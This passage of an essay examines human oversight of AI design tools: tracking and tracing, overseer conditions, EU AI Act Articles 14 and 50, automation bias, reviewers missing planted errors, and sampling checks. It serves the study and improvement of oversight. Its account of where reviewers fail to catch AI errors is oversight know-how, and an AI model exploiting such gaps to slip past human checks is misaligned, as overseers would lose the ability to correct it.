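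The abstract of the published version says that exposure to MAP-Elites galleries "significantly enhanced" engagement and led to better designs. But this claim is based on comparing people who opened at least one of the four galleries, including the random one, with people who opened none. Some of the paper's evidence does favour MAP-Elites. Improvement correlated with the share of time spent in the speed and wheel galleries (0.32 and 0.36), while the correlation for the random gallery was weaker (0.16) and not significant. The discussion section is closer to the preprint, saying that neither kind of gallery is necessarily more valuable.

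Swansea University's press release, *Can AI make us more creative?* (2025), went further, saying that people who "were shown" AI suggestions spent more time, produced better designs and felt more involved. In the online study, people chose whether to look at the suggestions, and the researchers did not ask them how involved they felt. The release also mentions more than 800 participants, but the researchers counted sessions and could not tell whether the same person had come back.

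It adds that people responded best to varied galleries that included bad ideas, and that this variety prevented early fixation. But the students' answers showed no significant preference for either gallery on any question, and neither study measured fixation. The release describes some of the cars as "deliberately imperfect", which SciTechDaily changed to "intentionally flawed". MAP-Elites does not make bad cars on purpose, but even the best car with very small wheels, for example, may be slow.

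### A wider range for one person, a narrower one for the group

Suggestions can also cause fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues gave 60 people a visual design task that began with an example. Participants with an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than those without one, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas.

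An optimiser and an image generator choose what to show in very different ways, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the experiment with the virtual hand. The optimiser is designed to test settings far from those it has already tried. The image generator responds to a prompt, so a person who describes something like the example will get more pictures like it.

A tool can widen each designer's range while narrowing the range of the group. Suppose five designers working alone each consider two styles of lamp, with no overlap, so the group considers ten. If a shared tool then shows them all the same five styles, each designer considers five styles instead of two, but the group's total falls from ten to five.

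In their 2024 study *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser asked people to write very short stories and randomly gave some of them access to story ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, but those stories also resembled one another more. An individual writer would have good reason to accept the help, because the loss of variety appears only when someone reads many of the stories together.

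A year later, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants in *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025). People working with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people working without it (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were much less diverse (by 0.86). The studies' tasks varied and their models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current design tools.

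Chan and colleagues measured range only within each person's work. When they divided the space into 256 smaller boxes, each optimiser user's best designs covered 2.3 boxes on average, compared with 1.7 in the other group. They did not report whether the 20 optimiser users ended up with similar designs. One participant suspected so, saying the result did not seem to reflect who they were. But the optimiser learned from each person's own reaches, so people with different arms and habits could have received different designs. A generator that produces the same output for everyone who enters the same prompt lacks this source of variety.

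### Novices and experts

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the less creative writers gained the most. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend their optimiser for designers who know little about the problem. Both fit Takagi's older lighting experiment, in which choosing among evolved versions helped beginners but did not significantly help experienced designers.

Expertise can mean having better ideas or being better at carrying them out, and a tool may replace one without the other. A beginner with a clear idea for a lighting scheme might still need help setting up the lamps, while an expert who has run out of ideas might welcome a strange suggestion and then want to do the rest by hand. A study that gives people a single tool for the whole task can't separate the effect of help with ideas from the effect of help with carrying them out.

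Experiments with optimisers offer little direct evidence about experts. Chan and colleagues tested only novices. Most participants in the first study by Niwa and colleagues had practical experience of interface design, and they too got better results from the optimiser than by hand. However, their experience had little chance to help them because of the hidden formula. Neither study compared novices and experts on the same task with the same tools.

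### Feeling in control and having an influence

Where researchers decided who used which tool, they can attribute the average differences to the tools. Where people decided for themselves, they can't.

| Finding | Who decided which tool people used | Did the tool cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Less sense of agency when an optimiser leads | The researchers | Yes, in two separate experiments |
| Less overshoot with an optimiser | The researchers | Yes, though extra time and practice may explain part of it |
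| More agency when designers can write requests to the optimiser | The researchers | Yes |
| Longer sessions and better cars with galleries | The users | Unknown |
| Better but more similar stories with AI ideas | The researchers | Yes, for the model tested |

The agency scores in these experiments come from questionnaires, so they measure how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much people changed the result.

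The optimiser users in the first experiment had a lot of influence over the program's proposals. After the ten random designs, every proposal depended on their earlier reaches, and a few clumsy reaches could have changed the direction of the search. One participant wondered whether their bad performance had caused a strange proposal. But users could not use this influence to get what they wanted, so they unsurprisingly reported little agency.

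The opposite can also happen. Suppose a designer asks for larger text, and the language model picks the third of the optimiser's eight candidates, explaining that it has larger text. The designer will probably feel that the program responded to the request. But if the model would have picked the third candidate anyway, the request had no effect on the choice, and the explanation would still be the same.

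A tool could check whether a designer's request affects its choices by running each choice twice, once with the request and once with the request left blank, and counting how often the pick changes. A different pick shows only that the request had some effect, so someone would also have to compare the new design with the request to find out whether designers get what they ask for. A designer can check a request for larger text by looking at the page, but has to wait for the next test to check a request for greater accuracy.

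## When does a human in the loop amount to meaningful oversight?

Meaningful oversight requires someone who can understand, judge, change and stop what a system does, and who has reason to do so. A designer who can change a result therefore does not necessarily oversee the tool that produced it. Most research on oversight concerns weapons, medicine and government decisions, where a mistake does more harm than an unattractive design, so some of the ideas need adjusting for design tools.

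### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. It argues that a person can be in the loop and still lack control. The person may have too little information or too few options, as when the whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. The person may also influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more.

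Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would have behaved differently if these had been different. They give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. Its answers were right, but it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

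A design tool can fail in the same way. Suppose someone wants a tall lamp to stand on the floor, and the tool makes one. If it would also have made a tall lamp for a shelf, because most lamps in its training pictures were tall, the person got what they wanted without controlling it. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have moral reasons in mind, such as sparing civilians, whereas a designer's reasons are mostly about looks, use and cost.)

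Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designed or used the system and is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be at the controls. A pilot should check before a flight whether the collision-avoidance system will let them do their duty, but has to trust engineers and inspectors about much of how it works. If the engineers were careless, they may be responsible for an accident. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably hard.

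The definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons count. They could be a programmer's or a legislator's, and a system that tracks them could still pursue a bad goal. A banner tool that enforces a minimum click-through rate may therefore be under meaningful human control, but much of that control belongs to whoever set the minimum, not to the designer choosing the banners.

### Four conditions for an overseer

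Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, do not count.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about what the system is doing, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did. They don't need perfect knowledge.
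- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders fails this condition.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role is for.

The first two conditions may be connected in people's minds. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in which a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. These results describe how participants felt, not what they knew, but someone who feels ignorant and uninvolved is unlikely to look hard for problems.

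Intentions are the hardest of the four to build into a tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that interface designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. In a design studio, the danger is usually more ordinary, such as a reviewer who has a reason to approve images because their pay depends on how many they approve.

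### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these ideas into legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the makers of a high-risk AI system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

1. understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
2. stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output;
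3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Abilities 1 and 3 correspond to epistemic access, and 4 and 5 to causal power. Ability 2 relates somewhat to self-control, but awareness of a bias is a weak defence against it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* also objects that the law focuses on makers and does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. None of the five abilities concerns the overseer's intentions.

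As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set Article 14's starting date at 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A tool for designing lamps or posters would normally not be high-risk. Under the regulation, software meant only to assist users or optimise performance does not have a safety function, even if it is part of a regulated product.

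Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026 and affects many more creative tools. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write published text that informs people about matters of public interest must label the text as AI-made. No label is required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge, who must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not qualify. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies. The Commission gives an example of inadequate review in which a second AI system reviews and edits an article before a human editor checks the grammar. A design process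 in which an AI selects the outputs and an artist glances at them has much the same structure.

The exception covers only text, so careful review by an art director does not remove the duty to label a deepfake. The guidelines count an AI picture of a product as a deepfake if it can mislead buyers, for instance by making the product look more appealing than it is. They do not count an invented castle in a video game. For evidently artistic or fictional works, the label may be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

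Companies that provide generators have a separate duty to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives generators released before August until 2 December 2026 to comply. That extra time has ended, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) also notes.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

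Legal authority to reject an output is useful only if people notice when they should reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully themselves. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow bad advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the protection these policies assume. Police in London, for example, judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms, but usually to detain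 people the algorithm recommended releasing.

Green's second objection is that a nominal overseer can create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and reduces the accountability of those who sold or chose it. The evidence comes from government algorithms and older automation. Not all of it is negative, since child-welfare staff in one American county overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

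Newer studies have planted errors in AI output and counted how many of them reviewers caught. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

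At those rates, most of the experts' objections would be mistaken when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 AI ratings are wrong. The experts would catch about four, miss about six, and object to nine of the 90 correct ratings. With about two thirds of their objections mistaken, a manager might reasonably start ignoring them.

AI assistance can make review easier, however. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations for its answers to people checking debt cases. Reviewers who used it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They worked 24% to 34% faster, depending on the item, and overall accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. A citation gives the reviewer something to check. A design tool could similarly show the load and the test result next to the word "stable", but it has no document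 to cite for "elegant".

### Deciding and creating

Comparing people who have AI help with people who don't shows whether the AI is useful, but not whether the person is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore also compared human–AI teams with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) made the same comparisons for generative AI, using 420 papers. The table gives the average differences, in standard deviations.

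| Human–AI team compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| The better of the human and the AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended on the task. Teams did 0.27 worse than the better partner when they chose from a fixed set of options. They did 0.19 better when they created something open-ended, but with only 34 results the true figure could be zero (95% interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

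By this definition, picking a lamp from nine is a decision task, while prompting and editing are creation tasks. The tasks in these experiments had a measurable standard of success, but the only standard for a lamp in someone's own bedroom is their taste, so it doesn't follow that people are poor judges of their own lamps.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered even more. In one set of experiments covered by the 2024 analysis, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. A designer should therefore contribute most when judging what a client will find beautiful, and least when judging which banner will get more clicks, a task at which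 professional designers did no better than guessing.

The 2026 analysis also links better results to having the person and the AI do different parts of the work. It links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. Both of the 2026 links are exploratory, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures with only small human checks. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. An average score is also an incomplete test of oversight, since an overseer who adds nothing on most days may still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

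### Five loops compared

The table applies the conditions to five arrangements from earlier sections. It omits the condition of fitting intentions because the person in any of the five could be conscientious or indifferent.

| Loop | Whose reasons does the result track? | What can the person change? | What can they know? | Can they stay attentive? | Who can answer for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
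| Choosing by eye | The person's, within a space set by others | The next round, and when to stop | How each candidate looks | For 10 to 20 rounds | The person for looks, the tool's maker for the range |
| Preference optimiser | The person's, if their taste stays the same | Their answers, but seldom the questions | The designs shown, but rarely why they appear | Yes, if it needs few answers | The person and the model's builder |
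| Choice within a computed constraint | The person's above the limit, the rule-setter's below it | Which permitted design wins | Little about what the limit removed | Yes, with the hopeless options gone | Whoever set the limit |
| AI selector with a human goal | The person's original goal, but no later change of mind | The goal, the settings and the final pick | The last forms, and the others only from records | Hardly, during hours of waiting | Whoever set up the run, if they understand the selector |
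| Prompted generator with final approval | The person's, as far as the words express them | Whether to accept, reject, edit or ask again | How the picture looks, but not its sources | For one picture, but not for hundreds | The approver, for what they could check |

Choosing by eye comes closest to meaningful oversight when only looks matter, but the person can't know by looking whether a lamp will tip over. A computed constraint can handle that, if someone who understands the limit can also change it. The AI selector is weakest on knowledge and attention, but this weakness isn't inherent. The faster version of Mutator let the artist overrule the AI's choices during the run, which improves nearly every cell in the AI selector's row.

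Human oversight varies the most with prompted generators, because one person may spend a day reworking a single picture while another uses the same software and has to approve 1,000 pictures in an eight-hour day. The second person has about 29 seconds per picture, which is long enough to notice an extra finger but not to find out whether the picture copies another artist's work.

### The price of looking

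Reviewing all 1,600 choices in a Mutator run at ten seconds each would take about 4.4 hours, which is longer than the run itself. An artist who sees only the final form has reviewed none of these choices. They can still reject the result, but they don't know which alternatives it was chosen over.

Reviewing a random sample of 60 contests takes only ten minutes. If the artist would have reversed 5% of the AI's choices, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the artist also overlooks more than half of such cases, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, the chance of noticing one falls to about 74%. A sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover a habit, such as a tendency to choose spirals, but it would include any single important choice only about 4% of the time.

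How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs. Checking every figure in a brief takes nine look-ups of three minutes each, or 27 minutes, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking everything therefore saves time if more than 4.5% of the briefs (27/600) contain an error. The threshold would be far lower for a lamp that might start a fire.

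The experiment also compared levels of effort, with 25 faulty briefs at each level.

| Look-ups | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The reviewer was a language model, so people might do better or worse. But the limit in the first row applies to anyone. Rereading a brief will not reveal a wrong figure that looks plausible.

### What liking cannot show

If two lamps look identical but one has a weak joint, a person who sees only pictures of them can't tell which one has it, however good their eye is.

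Suppose 80 of 100 bench designs would hold an adult, and a designer likes 30 of the 100 for reasons unrelated to strength. About 24 of those 30 will hold, still 80%, so the designer's approval adds no information about strength. Approval can even mislead if better-looking designs perform worse, as in the drone study, where seeing pictures made people less likely to choose the best performers.

A reviewer who approves images one at a time can miss bias, because it usually belongs to a set of images rather than to any one of them. Suppose a generator draws engineers as men nine times in ten. Each portrait may be excellent, and the reviewer has no reason to object to any of them. Seeing ten together helps, because a generator that drew men and women equally often would produce nine or more men in only about 1% of such sets.

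A picture may show no visible trace of its origin. A designer who loves an image of a jellyfish cannot tell whether it closely resembles someone else's unless they know the other picture. The machine-readable marks that European law now requires record that an AI system made the image, but not whose work the system learned from. Looking harder at one picture is therefore not enough, and people need a load test to check strength, a whole set of images to check for bias, and a search or a production record to check origin.

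### Does control move up or shrink?

Handing over individual choices may simply move a person's control to a higher level. An architect doesn't lay the bricks, but few people would say the bricklayer therefore controls the building. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar dispute about weapons. Some critics insist a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think commanders can keep enough control by planning the operation properly. The tracking condition is compatible with the second view, as long as the system responds to the commanders' reasons.

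Control at a higher level can also affect more of the output. Designers using GUIDE, for example, could shape the style of screens they would never see. The findings on dividing work between person and program also give some support to having the person set goals and rules while the program searches.

The opposing argument is that the higher-level job often involves less than it seems to. An artist who types "a chicken" has decided very little about the result. Someone who writes a rule may not know what it excludes until they see examples. Green cites older research showing that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. A designer who has spent a year approving an AI's layouts may be less able to say what is wrong with one.

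Which side is right depends largely on whether the person can say in advance what they would object to. For strength, cost or minimum text size they usually can, and a program will apply the rule more reliably than a tired person. In matters of taste, people often discover what they want by looking. The Picbreeder user who saw a teapot in an egg could not have asked for it beforehand. If such a person stops selecting, they lose some of their control over the goal.

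A company could test whether its own staff provide meaningful oversight. It could give two designers different aims, have each direct the same tool, and ask strangers to match the results to the aims. If the strangers do no better than guessing, the designers have little control over the results. To test final approval, the company could plant known faults in some of the images awaiting sign-off. If an approver passes all 500 images in a week, including 25 with planted faults, that person was in the loop for every image but provided no oversight of those faults. Without planted faults, the 500 approvals would not show whether the approver was checking properly, since the images might all have been good.

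### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Collecting new human ratings is the best-supported form of oversight. Only new votes showed that people liked images picked for a high HPSv3 score less than unoptimised ones. The votes have to be collected after the optimisation, because the score was trained on older ones, and come from people whose taste matters for the job. Ratings only measure how much people like a design, so they won't reveal structural flaws such as a weak joint.

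Judging a design before seeing its score should reduce automation bias, but the evidence is indirect. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their own ratings, even where they recognised that the AI's rating was wrong, and they followed the AI in only 16% of the cases where it was right. Judging first may therefore make people resist good advice as well as bad. The best order also depends on what is being judged. It makes sense to look at a design before reading its score when judging beauty, but the drone researchers suggested the reverse for performance.

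The case for sampling rejected candidates rests on arithmetic and a few examples, such as the beautiful ammonites that Mutator's researchers counted as failures, rather than on a controlled trial. But sampling takes little effort. If a designer looks at 20 random rejects and would have kept four, the best estimate is that they disagree with a fifth of the rejections. The 95% interval is wide, from about 6% to 44%, but even at the lower end, a tool that discards thousands of designs would be discarding hundreds the designer would want. Designs that only just missed a limit deserve a separate look, because a small prediction error could have removed them.

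FontCraft's users valued undo, which also suits design work because changes are usually easy to reverse until somebody prints or builds the result. A stop button protects people only if someone is watching and knows when to press it, and few artists will watch a three-hour run. Saved generations are more useful to them, because once the run has finished they can return to the point where the search went wrong. Neither safeguard helps once a lamp has been sold, so someone has to check its wiring before it is approved.
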